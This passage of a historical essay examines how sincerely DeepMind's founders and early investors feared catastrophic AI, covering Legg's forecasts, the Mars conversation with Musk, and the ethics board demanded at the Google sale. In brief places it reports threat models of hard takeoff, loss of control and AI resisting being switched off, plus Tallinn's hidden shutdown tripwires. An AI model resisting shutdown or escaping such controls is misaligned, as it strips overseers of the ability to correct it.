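Wood explained that this was frightening because an algorithm close to human level on a desktop computer might suddenly become superintelligent on a supercomputer, with completely unpredictable results. In this scenario, researchers cause the hard takeoff by moving a program to faster hardware, so the machine doesn't have to redesign itself. Legg's final point was that by the early 2020s there would be "no practical theory of Friendly AI". Several groups would be able to build a superintelligent machine without knowing how to make it safe.

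A thousandfold increase in speed may not make a program much more intelligent, in which case the researchers would get a warning rather than a catastrophe. One of Wood's readers suspected that even far larger computers might not be enough. Another, Dirk Bruere, thought people probably had to understand AGI before they could create Friendly AI, and that might be too late. Wood considered two responses and saw problems with both. Researchers could switch from AGI to Friendly AI, but they worked independently in many countries and nobody could direct them. Or people could look for reasons to think AGI would take longer, which he considered reckless given how fast the field seemed to be moving.

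### The 2011 interview

Legg gave his best-known warning in June 2011, when DeepMind already had investors. People often cite it alongside the thesis and the talk as if it also came before the company.

Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong user, approached Legg for the interview while emailing researchers to find out how academics saw the risks of AI. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reproduced his standard message, in which Kruel said he was not a journalist and was asking on behalf of a community blog. He introduced Legg to readers as a computer scientist who had worked on theoretical models of superintelligent machines, and did not mention DeepMind. The interview therefore did little to promote the company, but readers also could not take Legg's interest in it into account.

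Kruel asked Legg by what years he saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. Kruel then asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. Legg thought humans would probably go extinct eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but he distinguished extinction within a million years from extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. For extinction within that year, he wrote, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he did not think anybody had a good estimate.

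Legg was answering a question about badly made AI, so his range is not an estimate of the overall chance that AI will kill everyone. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that people would make AI badly, for example, would multiply Legg's range by 30% and get an overall risk of 1.5% to 15%. Legg was more definite when he compared dangers, calling AI "my number 1 risk for this century" and putting an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens.

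Some later quotations of Legg made him sound more certain than he was. NZEdge's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* (2014) summarized a Huffington Post article about Google's purchase of DeepMind. It put his sentence about eventual extinction next to the phrase "number 1 risk for this century", but left out his mention of a million years and his range of 5% to 50%. A reader could easily conclude that Legg expected AI to wipe out humanity, probably within a hundred years.

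Several of his other answers were more cautious. He expected the people who built the first human-level AGI to scale it up to well beyond human level, after which the machine would probably begin to improve itself. That might happen very fast, or diminishing returns from extra computing power might make it impossible. "We just don't know", he wrote. He wanted far more money for work on the risks, but he thought the main obstacle was cultural, since few researchers took seriously the idea of human-level AI in their lifetimes. He also worried that by the time mainstream researchers became concerned, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

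Kruel also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably safe before they tried to build AGI. Legg saw a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers could usefully study some theoretical questions, but they could not make AGI safe without understanding what it was or how it would work. One objection is that researchers can study a range of possible designs, check which are safe and only then build one. Legg's answer to Kruel was convenient for someone who had just started an AGI company, because it makes the builders of AGI the natural people to make it safe. But he did not adopt it to defend a company that already had investors, because he had taken much the same position in August 2009.

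When asked about milestones, Legg said he thought human-level AI would be near when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw sensory input and apply what it learned in one game to another. DeepMind later became known for a program that learned to play Atari games from screen images.

### What Legg stood to gain and lose

Legg won the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize when he completed his doctorate, according to the speaker's biography in *Machine super intelligence*, Wood's (2009) announcement of the Halloween talk. If he had hoped for that prize, he would have had a reason to praise the Singularity Institute. But the Swiss National Science Foundation, a public body, had paid for the research and also awarded him a postdoctoral grant. He could probably have earned the degree and the grant with the mathematics alone.

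In his doctoral thesis, Legg listed eight speakers from the Singularity Institute's 2007 conference to show that serious people had begun to discuss advanced AI. One was Peter Thiel, whose money helped to start DeepMind less than three years later. Legg probably wasn't trying to court an investor, since he had not yet met Hassabis and a thesis would be an unusual place to do it. But the list shows that by 2008 he knew a wealthy investor was interested in the subject.

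Legg had also given up a career as a software engineer and gone back to university because he believed AGI was coming. He told TIME that he first predicted human-level AI for the 2020s while working in that job, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The career change suggests that he held the belief sincerely, but he may have given up less than it seems, since he told Despres that a regular office job was "totally and absolutely not for me". It is also evidence that he expected AGI, which does not mean he feared it.

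The interview with Despres contains better evidence about Legg's motives, although a wiki is a weak source. The interview probably dates from about 2008, because Legg referred to his thesis but mentioned neither DeepMind nor University College London. He thought he might well end up applying machine learning to finance, which suggests that he had no AGI company to promote. He also said he would like to make a significant contribution to AI safety but was "not expecting much", because the problem was tricky. He would hardly have predicted so little success if he had wanted to exploit the subject.

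It is less clear whether Legg wrote the post and gave the talk of 2009 before he began discussing a company. He met Hassabis at some point that year, and Hassabis began preparing to meet Thiel at about the time of the August post. Nothing in Wood's account suggests that Legg was looking for money at the Birkbeck talk, which was free and drew only 50 people.

Legg's audience, however, was likely to welcome what he said. estropico's *ExtroBritannia* (2009) had advertised the meeting on the Extropy mailing list, an online forum for transhumanists. A warning about superintelligence could earn a speaker respect at such a meeting, as it could on LessWrong, which Yudkowsky had founded.

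Other AI researchers were less receptive to such concerns. In August 2009 a panel of the main American society for AI researchers reported that it was sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of control. Its members wanted to reassure the public. In 2023, Legg told TIME that when he raised AGI and its risks with people applying to DeepMind, many "found that sort of thing completely bonkers". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field, had thought his forecast "pretty crazy".

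In the comments on *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post from the end of 2009 with his annual forecast for AI, Legg (2009) wrote that most of the AGI researchers he knew did not mention AGI in their papers "for fear of being labelled a crank". Legg himself put the word "superintelligence" in the title of his thesis, published his forecasts under his own name and gave a talk on the subject to his own department, the Gatsby Unit, whose good opinion he needed. The penalty for this was not severe, since there was a suggestion that he write a paper with some of the Gatsby neuroscientists on what AGI designers could learn from the brain. Most of the ridicule he remembered in 2023 was about the idea that AGI was near, so he might have faced much of it even if he had not mentioned danger.

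In the same comments, Carl Shulman, a researcher who studied the future of AI, pointed out that Josh Tenenbaum, an expert on minds and machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, strongly disagreed with Legg's dates. Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right". He may only have been polite, but someone who saw AGI chiefly as a way to get rich would be unlikely to hope for that.

### How his forecast has held up

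Legg had settled on 2025 as the likely year for roughly human-level AGI about a decade before he had any investors. At the end of 2009 he worked out the forecast more carefully. Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009), a blog post from that December, repeated his figures, which is good evidence that he did not adjust them later. The table compares his 2009 figures with his answers to Kruel and with a survey of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI, summarised in AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. The survey asked when AI would pass a Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation.

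| Forecast | Early date | Central date | Late date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, end of 2009 | 2018 (start of his 90% range) | 2025 (most likely year), 2028 (average) | 2036 (end of his 90% range) |
| Legg, June 2011 | 2018 (10% chance by then) | 2028 (50%) | 2050 (90%) |
| Conference attendees, 2009 (AI Impacts) | 2020 (10%) | 2040 (50%) | 2075 (90%) |

Even people at an AGI conference gave a median date 12 years later than Legg's, so he was not simply repeating what his circle believed.

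Legg argued in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that computing power would soon stop being the obstacle. He expected the fastest supercomputers to reach an exaflop by about 2020. Frontier, in the United States, was the first to do so on the standard test, in 2022. The remaining obstacle was finding the right algorithms, which he thought researchers would do with help from neuroscience. Shulman asked how he could be 90% sure of an 18-year window when other well-informed people disagreed. Legg replied that few people followed neuroscience, AI and computing trends together, and that those he had asked gave similar dates, though he admitted they might be unrepresentative.

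Legg may have accepted this point. In 2009 he gave at most a 10% chance that AGI would arrive after 2036, and eighteen months later he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2050. His central estimate barely changed, but he had become much less sure of it. At the end of 2011 he said he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language that it had learned for itself. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could play games, hold a conversation and control a robot arm, came fairly close to that description in 2022, more than two years later than he had predicted.

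The year Legg had thought most likely for AGI passed without it, at least by his own standard. In 2009 he had predicted that sceptics would deny AGI's arrival when it came, but by September 2026 he himself thought it premature to declare AGI achieved, according to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026). On 25 November he gave a provisional 65% chance that "Minimal AGI", his term for a system that can do at least the cognitive tasks people can typically do, would arrive before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

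Legg's new estimate sounds like his old one but is far bolder. In 2011 he gave a 40% chance that human-level machine intelligence would arrive between 2018 and 2028, or about 4 percentage points a year if spread evenly. Anyone who still held those odds at the end of 2026, with no AGI yet, would give it about a 7% chance of arriving in 2027. Legg must have raised his estimate a lot because of recent progress, unless "Minimal AGI" is much easier to reach than the human-level machine intelligence Kruel had asked about.

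The bleakest line on Legg's Halloween slide has also remained true. In 2023 he still described safety as a problem researchers had yet to solve, and in September 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls.

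## Demis Hassabis and DeepMind while it was raising money

Legg wrote about the danger of superintelligent machines before he had a company to promote, but Hassabis left no comparable record. He said very little in public about catastrophic AI risk between 2010 and 2015, and his clearest statements date from after Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Journalists did not report the most striking remark from his fundraising years until long afterwards.

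### Peter Thiel and the Singularity Summit

Hassabis first mentioned DeepMind in public in August 2010, on the opening slide of "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI", his talk at the Singularity Summit. According to Hodson, he told the audience that the two routes researchers had tried to AGI were both wrong. Some had tried to write down all the rules a thinking machine would need, but he believed the brain was too subtle for that. Others were copying the brain's physical networks, which he compared to mapping every star in the universe. He wanted to borrow the brain's general methods instead, such as the way it replays experiences during sleep and draws lessons from them.

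Hodson's account of the talk includes no warning. Hassabis apparently discussed only how to build AGI, even though the institute behind the conference was by then known for its warnings about badly designed AI, and sounding worried would have been a good way to win favour there. DeepMind's mission statement was equally hopeful. The company would "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else.

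But Hassabis reached his first big investor through someone who was afraid of AI. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a *New York Times* investigation, reported that all three DeepMind founders had a connection to Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky would probably have been less willing to help founders who dismissed the danger.

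At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Thiel said he worried less about a robot uprising than about waiting too long for the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence races ahead of ours. He thought the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. Thiel supplied most of the money in DeepMind's first round, so a founder who wanted to please him would have promised fast progress instead of warning about risks.

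Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, gives Thiel another motive. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of the book, Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else believed in AGI. By late 2012 he would put in no more money, because DeepMind had become too expensive and AI too mainstream. The reviewer found the second reason bizarre for 2012. Another early investor described DeepMind's work as "finding God's algorithm", according to *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, The Spectator's 2026 review of the book. Investors like these were attracted by what AGI might do for the world, so warning them about its dangers would have been a poor way to raise money.

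### Jaan Tallinn

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped build Skype, became one of DeepMind's early investors. He told Edge, an online magazine, that he came across Yudkowsky's writing in 2009, while a lawsuit was keeping him from his work at Skype. He became convinced that powerful AI would not turn out well unless people worked to ensure it, and he began giving money to groups that studied threats to human survival.

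In May 2011 Tallinn discussed the Singularity Institute by phone with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) is a paraphrased transcript of the call that both men edited. Tallinn put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits. He said this made him think like someone with a terminal disease, who wants to stay alive and has little interest in improving his daily life. He hoped researchers would develop practical tools such as tripwires, hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if it behaved unexpectedly.

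Karnofsky thought this was premature, like trying to design Facebook before the internet existed. In the emails that followed, he also asked why an advanced AI could not just report the likely results of different actions, the way Google Maps suggests a route without driving the car. Tallinn replied that such a system would be unstable, because someone could turn it into a powerful agent by connecting it to a simple program with a goal.

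Dario Amodei was also on the call, ten years before he co-founded Anthropic. Tallinn had compared safety research to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or one that looked very different from what people imagined, in which case trying to defuse it might set it off. He thought it most likely that ideas such as "friendly AI" would not apply to the systems people eventually built.

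Tallinn did not mention DeepMind on the call, but his answers help explain why he would fund a company trying to build AGI when he was so afraid of it. He expected that if anyone made the Singularity Institute's work obsolete, it would be neuroscientists and AGI start-ups. He also thought the world needed many more safety-conscious research groups, "be they commercial or not", and he knew of only two to five. DeepMind was an AGI start-up run by a neuroscientist, and Legg had been writing about the risks since 2008.

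But money for a careful team may also speed up everyone else by attracting talent and rivals to the field. Backing the team reduces the danger only if somebody would have built AGI fairly soon anyway and the careful team has a real chance of building it first. Tallinn later told Edge that he had become much calmer about AI, perhaps because he had spent more time with AI companies, whose people he considered well-meaning. He may have learned something reassuring about them, or simply come to like them.

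Tallinn's fear seems to have been sincere, since he also described it to people who had nothing to offer him. In August 2011 he told a physics conference in Copenhagen that he was concerned machines more intelligent than humans would wipe us out. A physicist who blogged about the talk the next day, in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), was polite but expected AI to take much longer and admitted to not taking the matter very seriously.

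Tallinn's sincerity makes the early-record argument harder to apply to DeepMind. Founders have a reason to sound safety-conscious when an investor is looking for safety-conscious teams, so what DeepMind's founders told Tallinn about danger is weak evidence of what they believed. His decision to invest may be slightly better evidence, because he had studied the arguments and might have noticed a founder who had only learned the vocabulary. But he also stood to make money, and Hodson put the early investors' return at 5,000%.

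### The conversation about Mars

Hassabis's best-known warning to an investor was to Elon Musk. They met in 2012 at a conference organised by Thiel's investment fund, and Hassabis then visited Musk's rocket factory. Over lunch, Musk said he wanted to settle Mars so that humanity could survive a disaster on Earth. According to Metz and colleagues, Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy them there. In Isaacson's *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023), Hassabis told Musk to add AI to his list of threats, because machines might surpass humans and decide to dispose of them. Musk said nothing for almost a minute. He soon invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

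Both accounts appeared eleven years after the lunch. Isaacson quoted Hassabis on the visit but paraphrased the warning. He placed Musk's bitter argument over AI with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, at Musk's birthday party in 2013, while Metz and colleagues placed it at his 2015 party. Memories of private conversations from these years are not reliable in detail. In Maureen Dowd's 2017 account of the Mars story in *Vanity Fair*, Musk mentioned the danger of AI first, as a reason to have a refuge on Mars, and Hassabis answered that AI would simply follow.

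If Dowd's version is right, Hassabis was replying to someone who was already worried, so the story is poor evidence that Hassabis was worried himself. If the 2023 versions are right, he raised the danger with Musk, a very rich man who had just told him he feared for humanity's survival and who then invested $5 million in DeepMind. DeepMind needed backers, since Thiel stopped investing towards the end of that year.

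That doesn't mean Hassabis planned it. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk had never considered this danger, so Hassabis could not have been repeating a fear he knew Musk held. A more typical investor might have avoided a company whose founder talked like this.

Musk seems to have wanted more than profit. In 2014 he told CNBC that he was not looking for a return on such investments and liked "to just keep an eye on what's going on", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk called AI an existential risk for human civilization*. Google had already bought his shares by then, so this was easy to say. But Isaacson reported that at the end of 2013, Musk and Luke Nosek of Thiel's fund had tried to raise enough money to stop DeepMind's sale to Google. During a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour in a closet on a Skype call with Hassabis, and Musk told him that Page should not control the future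 of AI. An investor who cared only about his return would have been pleased to sell to Google, though Musk may have wanted control for himself.

Musk had also helped bring in the buyer, Google. He described DeepMind to Page a few weeks after the lunch with Hassabis, and Mallaby writes that Musk's boasts about the investment may have prompted Google's interest. If a warning about AI did persuade Musk to invest, it may have been worth far more to DeepMind than $5 million.

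Metz and colleagues later reported that Hassabis always told his employees DeepMind would stay independent, because he believed this was the best way to prevent its technology from becoming dangerous. Mallaby later wrote that Hassabis was never part of the Singularity crowd but shared its assumption that the safest course was a "singleton", in which a single project would build the first superintelligence. He sometimes talked about gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to build it, rather like the Manhattan Project.

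These remarks are better evidence than a pitch because employees were not deciding whether to invest. But they were deciding whether to join and stay, and the ideas suited DeepMind. If AI is safest when one independent team builds it, investors should fund that team and its rivals should give up. Metz and colleagues wrote that the founders wholeheartedly believed they were uniquely placed to protect the world because they understood the risks. Suleyman told them he saw no contradiction in this, since the aim was to reduce the harm from AI, not to stop it. Many people sincerely hold convenient beliefs, but a founder who did not fear AI would also have had good reasons to express these.

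### Reassurance after the sale

Once Google owned DeepMind, Hassabis no longer had to persuade investors. In late 2014 he was setting up an ethics board inside Google to consider the dangers of AI, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*, which drew on a profile in *MIT Technology Review*. The fullest statement under his own name from these years is a short essay he and his co-founders wrote for Edge.

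In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) wrote that they had long argued for taking the safety and ethics of AI "very seriously". But they described AI as a powerful technology like any other, with benefits that depended on careful use. They linked the "doomsday images" in the media to Hollywood films and said the reality was less extreme. They rejected the idea that human-level AI was just around the corner and said it would take a generation of talented researchers, which would give people time to deal with "subtle safety and ethical questions".

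The essay does not mention extinction or loss of control, and it is much milder than Legg's 2011 interview. Its timetable was probably also longer than his own, since his central date of 2028 was only thirteen years away and a generation usually means about twenty-five. Legg may have changed his mind, or he and his two co-authors may have settled on wording they could all accept.

Suleyman was blunter that June, telling a Bloomberg conference in London that existential risk had become "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues", according to eTeknix's *Google Scoffs at Artificial Intelligence Scarmongering* (2015). He called this "our perspective", as if speaking for the company. Business Insider's *Google* added that he showed slides of impending natural disasters as the sort of thing people should worry about. He said AI would be a tool, like a washing machine or a tractor,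 and that people would control it and limit its capabilities.

That comparison leaves out everything that had worried Legg. Nobody expects a tractor to pursue a goal or resist being switched off.

Hassabis also sounded relaxed when Dario De Toffoli, an old opponent from board-game tournaments, interviewed him on 21 October 2015 (De Toffoli (2015), in *Transcript of Demis Hassabis Interview with Dario De Toffoli*). He called AI "the most important technology ever" and thought the full version was many decades away. He said nothing about danger, but they had only about fifteen minutes and spent most of it on games. He also said that money had never been his goal and that he valued it for the freedom it gave him, though this is easier to say after selling a company. Hodson came to a similar view of him.

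In an early 2016 interview for Burton-Hill's *The Superhero of Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis accepted that people needed to consider the risks. But he thought computers were still far from matching human intellect, and he said that humans would always define a machine's goals. That would not reassure anyone who accepted the basic argument for AI risk, that the danger comes from people defining those goals badly. That year he also noted with satisfaction that, since meeting him, the physicist Stephen Hawking had stopped warning that AI could wipe out humanity.

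These statements count against the idea that DeepMind's founders used fear as publicity. In 2015, when they had a large audience and newspapers were eager for frightening quotations, they told people to calm down. Google had a business and a reputation to protect, and gained nothing if the public thought one of its laboratories might end the world. Hodson reported in 2019 that DeepMind still wanted to avoid scaring people with the prospect of AGI.

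A more cynical explanation, which also fits, is that the founders talked about danger to the few investors who cared about it and then dropped the subject when they had Google's money. The best evidence against this is that Hassabis gave no warning at the Singularity Summit before the sale, when it might have helped him, and that Legg had published his fears before there were any investors to impress.

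Suleyman's remarks don't help much in deciding between these explanations, because they seem to have been his own opinion. In 2023, after he had left Google, he called existential risk a "completely bonkers distraction" and said there were "like 101 more practical issues" to discuss (Confino, 2023, *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'*). He did care about harm from AI, and in Mallaby's account he was the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to make Google agree to an ethics and safety board. But his worries were different from Legg's, and he doesn't belong among the "DeepMind's founders" whom people cite as early believers in extinction risk.

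Hassabis's beliefs are harder to determine. He could have believed all along that advanced AI might be catastrophic, that it was decades away and that careful people had time to prepare. If so, both his remark about Mars in 2012 and the Edge essay he signed in 2015 could have been honest. He would also have been much less frightened than the Mars story suggests when quoted alone. In January 2016 he warned Musk in a private email that making AI open source could be dangerous. He did not need Musk's money by then, but OpenAI, which Musk had just helped to found, was a new competitor.

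## The ethics board DeepMind demanded when Google bought it

When Hassabis and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google in January 2014, they demanded that Google create an ethics board with a say in how Google used DeepMind's technology. Making that demand, unlike giving an interview, could have lost them money or even the whole deal.

### What the founders asked for

Google did not mention an ethics board when it confirmed the purchase on 26 January 2014. The public learned about the board from the technology news site The Information, whose report relied on unnamed sources. DeepMind had required the two companies to form a joint board that would make rules for what Google could do with the technology, according to *Google's DeepMind acquisition might be about search, not robots*, published in *The Verge* on 27 January. Senior people at DeepMind later confirmed that the board existed, according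 to *Deep Mind* (2018), a blog's copy of a January 2017 *Guardian* article.

At first, outsiders could only guess what worried the founders. Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, asked whether the board was a basic precaution or a last-ditch attempt to save humanity from extinction. They also asked whether it was linked to the seven robotics companies Google had bought in December. One of these, Boston Dynamics, had contracts with the US military, so the founders might have been thinking of armed robots rather than superintelligence.

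Five years later, Hodson reported that the two sides had signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. Senior barristers in London drafted it. It put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it was created, under the control of an Ethics Board. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the agreement was more than a cosmetic concession and gave DeepMind solid legal backing. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions, but it said that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

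According to Metz and colleagues, DeepMind's conditions for the sale to Google were that nobody could use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee its AGI.

DeepMind's founders would not have bothered to negotiate over who would control AGI unless they expected it to be built. It is less clear that they expected it to escape control. The reported terms fit a fear that an AGI could turn on humanity, but they also fit a fear that an obedient AGI would give Google or an army too much power.

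### How much Google paid

Google did not publish a price, and reporters gave different figures. On the day of the announcement, the news site Re/code reported $400 million, as quoted in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014). The Information reported more than $500 million. Later that year, 9to5Google reported over $600 million, Hodson $600 million, and Metz and colleagues $650 million. *The Guardian* reported £400 million.

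A pound was worth about $1.65 at the time, so £400 million was about $660 million. The British figure nearly matches the later American ones, and the best-supported price is between $600 million and $660 million. Re/code's figure looks like an early error. Someone may have mistaken pounds for dollars, though that is only a guess.

The sale price alone does not show whether the founders accepted less money in exchange for their ethics board. That would require knowing what price they could have got without it.

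### What the founders gave up

Facebook also wanted to buy DeepMind. According to Metz and colleagues, Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders a bigger payout than Google but would not agree to their conditions, and they turned him down. If this is right, their refusal is the clearest financial sacrifice in DeepMind's early record.

The size of the sacrifice is hard to judge. Hassabis owned about 21% of the company, so every extra $100 million on the price would have been worth about $21 million to him. But he was going to receive more than $100 million from Google anyway, and Hodson thought Hassabis cared about money only as a means to his life's work, so giving up more may not have been hard for him.

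Google also had attractions unrelated to ethics. Hodson reported that DeepMind would have Google's cash and computing power while operating as a separate entity, and Hassabis had always insisted on staying in London. Larry Page, who led the purchase, had said early in his career that he built Google solely to found an AI company. Hassabis may have thought Page would be the better owner even without an ethics board.

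The founders also did not need to sell, according to Hodson, because DeepMind had plenty of cash and Hassabis had sketched out a plan to pay for research by designing games. The company could have carried on if Google had walked away, so demanding an ethics board was less risky than it would have been for founders who were running out of money.

DeepMind's founders believed that no large company should control AGI, and they could have kept DeepMind independent, at least for a while. Musk was trying to raise money to help them do so. Instead, they sold to Google and relied on a contract. They may have reasoned that an independent DeepMind would fall behind richer rivals and have no influence over AGI, but this reasoning also favored a sale that made them rich.

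The founders lost some respect among other researchers for making the demand. One told Re/code that the ethics board smacked of self-aggrandisement and that the field was a very long way from needing to worry about the ethics of AI. The founders probably did not plan on this reaction, since they had negotiated in private and the news leaked.

### Whether founders without the fear would have asked

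Founders who sell their companies often ask for independence, and they can want it without fearing what the company makes. In February 2014, a month after DeepMind's sale, Facebook agreed to buy the messaging company WhatsApp, and one of WhatsApp's founders told its users that it would remain autonomous.

The same ordinary wish could explain why DeepMind's founders wanted a separate company with its own research programme, but it explains the ethics board less well. The board's main power would begin only once AGI existed, so it would not help the founders in an argument over next year's budget. It did not protect DeepMind's health division, which Google took over in November 2018, apparently with little warning. Founders who only wanted to keep a new owner at a distance would have bargained for something more useful. The military condition is even harder to explain by self-interest, because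 it ruled out customers and gave the founders nothing in return.

However, AGI would be enormously valuable if it did what Hassabis hoped. He told *The Observer* that he expected it to master subjects including cancer, climate change and financial systems. A founder who expected only good from such a machine would still want to be in charge of it. The founders had asked for oversight of AGI, and according to another of Hodson's sources, all three sat on the Ethics Board.

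A founder afraid of AGI might also want a seat on the board, if he trusted his own judgement more than Google's. But he would have shown his fear more clearly by giving outsiders the power to stop DeepMind itself. Metz and colleagues described the board as independent, which suggests that the founders may have asked for something like that. Without the contract or a list of members, nobody outside the companies can tell whether they got it.

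Suleyman's views are more direct evidence that someone could want the board without fearing extinction. In Mallaby's account, he was the founder who pressed Google hardest for it, yet in 2015 he called existential risk a distraction. *Book review* describes him as consistently focused on "medium to large risks" from AI. Because the board's keenest supporter did not share the fear of extinction, the demand isn't good evidence of that fear, though Legg and perhaps Hassabis may have backed it for a different reason.

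Invented numbers can show how much the conclusion depends on the story about Facebook. Suppose that 60% of founders who feared a catastrophe would have asked for such a board, and 30% of founders who did not fear one. The request alone would raise the probability that a founder was afraid from 50% to about 67%. Now suppose that three-quarters of the frightened founders who asked would also have refused a richer offer without the board, but only a third of the other founders who asked. Then 45% of frightened founders and 10% of the others would have done both, which raises the probability to about 82%. On these figures, slightly more than half of the evidence comes from the refusal of Facebook's money, which Metz and colleagues reported almost ten years after the event.

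### A board that may have met once

Hassabis was still setting up the board in late 2014, most of a year after the sale. Isaacson described what was probably its only meeting. He wrote that Page agreed to create a "safety council" with Musk as a member, and that it met once, at SpaceX. Page, Hassabis and Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, attended, along with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and a few others. Musk decided that the council was worthless.

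People usually date this meeting to 2015. Isaacson gave no date, but he wrote that Musk responded by hosting his own dinners on AI safety and approaching President Obama, whom he met in May 2015. This order puts the meeting in early 2015 or before. If it took place later in 2015, Musk was already discussing a rival laboratory with Altman when he met to advise Google on safety.

In January 2016, at a press conference about DeepMind's Go-playing program, a *Guardian* reporter asked Hassabis whether he would publish anything about the board. According to *Deep Mind*, he replied, "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well". He called it an internal board that discussed confidential matters. He said its main purpose so far had been to educate its members, and that it had not done anything major enough to announce.

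Reporters described the body so differently that they may not all have meant the same one.

| Account | Kind of body | Known members |
|---|---|---|
| The Information, January 2014 | A joint Google and DeepMind board that makes rules for using the technology | None named |
| Hassabis, January 2016 (*Deep Mind*) | An internal board whose members are still learning about the issues | He would not say |
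| Hodson, 2019 | A panel with a contractual right to control AGI | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman |
| Isaacson, 2023 | A safety council that met once | Musk; Page, Hassabis, Schmidt and Hoffman also attended |

Musk's council and Hassabis's ethics board were probably the same body, or at least began as one. A first meeting with outsiders such as Musk and Hoffman would fit Hassabis's remark about bringing everyone up to speed. But Musk did not work for Google, so it is odd that Hassabis called the board internal. By then Musk had also helped launch OpenAI, and Google could hardly keep discussing its AGI plans with him. Google may have dropped the outside members and kept only insiders, which would explain why Hodson wrote in 2019 as if the board still existed.

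If there was only one board and it never met again, Hassabis could truthfully say that DeepMind had convened it, but his statement that it was "progressing very well" was misleading.

*The Guardian* asked DeepMind and Google about the board several times between the sale and January 2017, and Hassabis's answer was the only one it got on the record. DeepMind would not say who was on the board or what it discussed. The company had good reasons to keep unreleased research confidential, but they did not justify hiding the reviewers' names. The secrecy also meant Google could break its promise without much embarrassment, since hardly anyone knew what it had agreed to.

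However, senior people at DeepMind publicly cited the board as one way the company was trying to "lead the way" on ethics, even though nobody outside the company could inspect it.

### The attempts to break free of Google

Even a well-drafted agreement would have been hard to enforce after the sale. Google had replaced the founders on DeepMind's board with its own directors. If DeepMind was the party entitled to enforce the contract, those directors would have had to order it to sue Google, its only shareholder. The founders may also have signed as individuals, which would have given them a better chance in court, but Hodson did not report who the parties were.

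It was also unclear when the Ethics Board's main power would begin, because the agreement covered AGI "whenever it may be created" and researchers disagree about what counts as AGI. By Legg's standard, the board would still have had no AGI to control in September 2026, although Google had been selling products built on DeepMind's research for years.

DeepMind also came to depend on Google's money. In 2017 it spent £200 million on staff and billed other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, £54 million for its services. Its losses rose from £282 million that year to £477 million in 2019. The founders had been able to refuse Google in 2013 because they had cash and a fallback plan to design games. By 2019 designing games would not have covered such losses, so they could not credibly threaten to leave with the company.

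The founders still had some influence. Hodson thought many employees were more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, which would rather have them at DeepMind than at Facebook or Apple. But he also reported that Alphabet had apparently delayed by two years the date when the founders could leave with their full payment, which gave each of them a financial reason to stay however the talks went. Page, their most sympathetic listener among Alphabet's leaders, stopped running the company in December 2019.

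*The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that DeepMind had spent years negotiating for more autonomy and had failed. The founders had wanted, among other ideas, a legal structure like those non-profit groups use, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Hassabis told staff that April that the talks were over. A board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

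Google's refusal is understandable. It had funded DeepMind for seven years and would have given up much of the return just as the research was becoming useful. Its executives would have found that hard to justify to shareholders even if they shared the founders' fears.

These attempts are better evidence of the founders' beliefs than anything they told journalists at the time. The founders had been rich and famous for years by then, and they were negotiating privately with the company that paid them. Ambition explains the attempts better than greed does. A non-profit structure would probably have limited what the founders could earn from AGI, but whoever ran an independent DeepMind would have had great power if it succeeded, and that person would presumably have been Hassabis.

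DeepMind has lost more of its independence since then. On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). He told staff that AGI felt close and that he wanted time to help make sure it went well for humanity. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the unit day to day, as a senior vice president under Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Some employees saw his lower title as a further loss of influence for the once-independent unit, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

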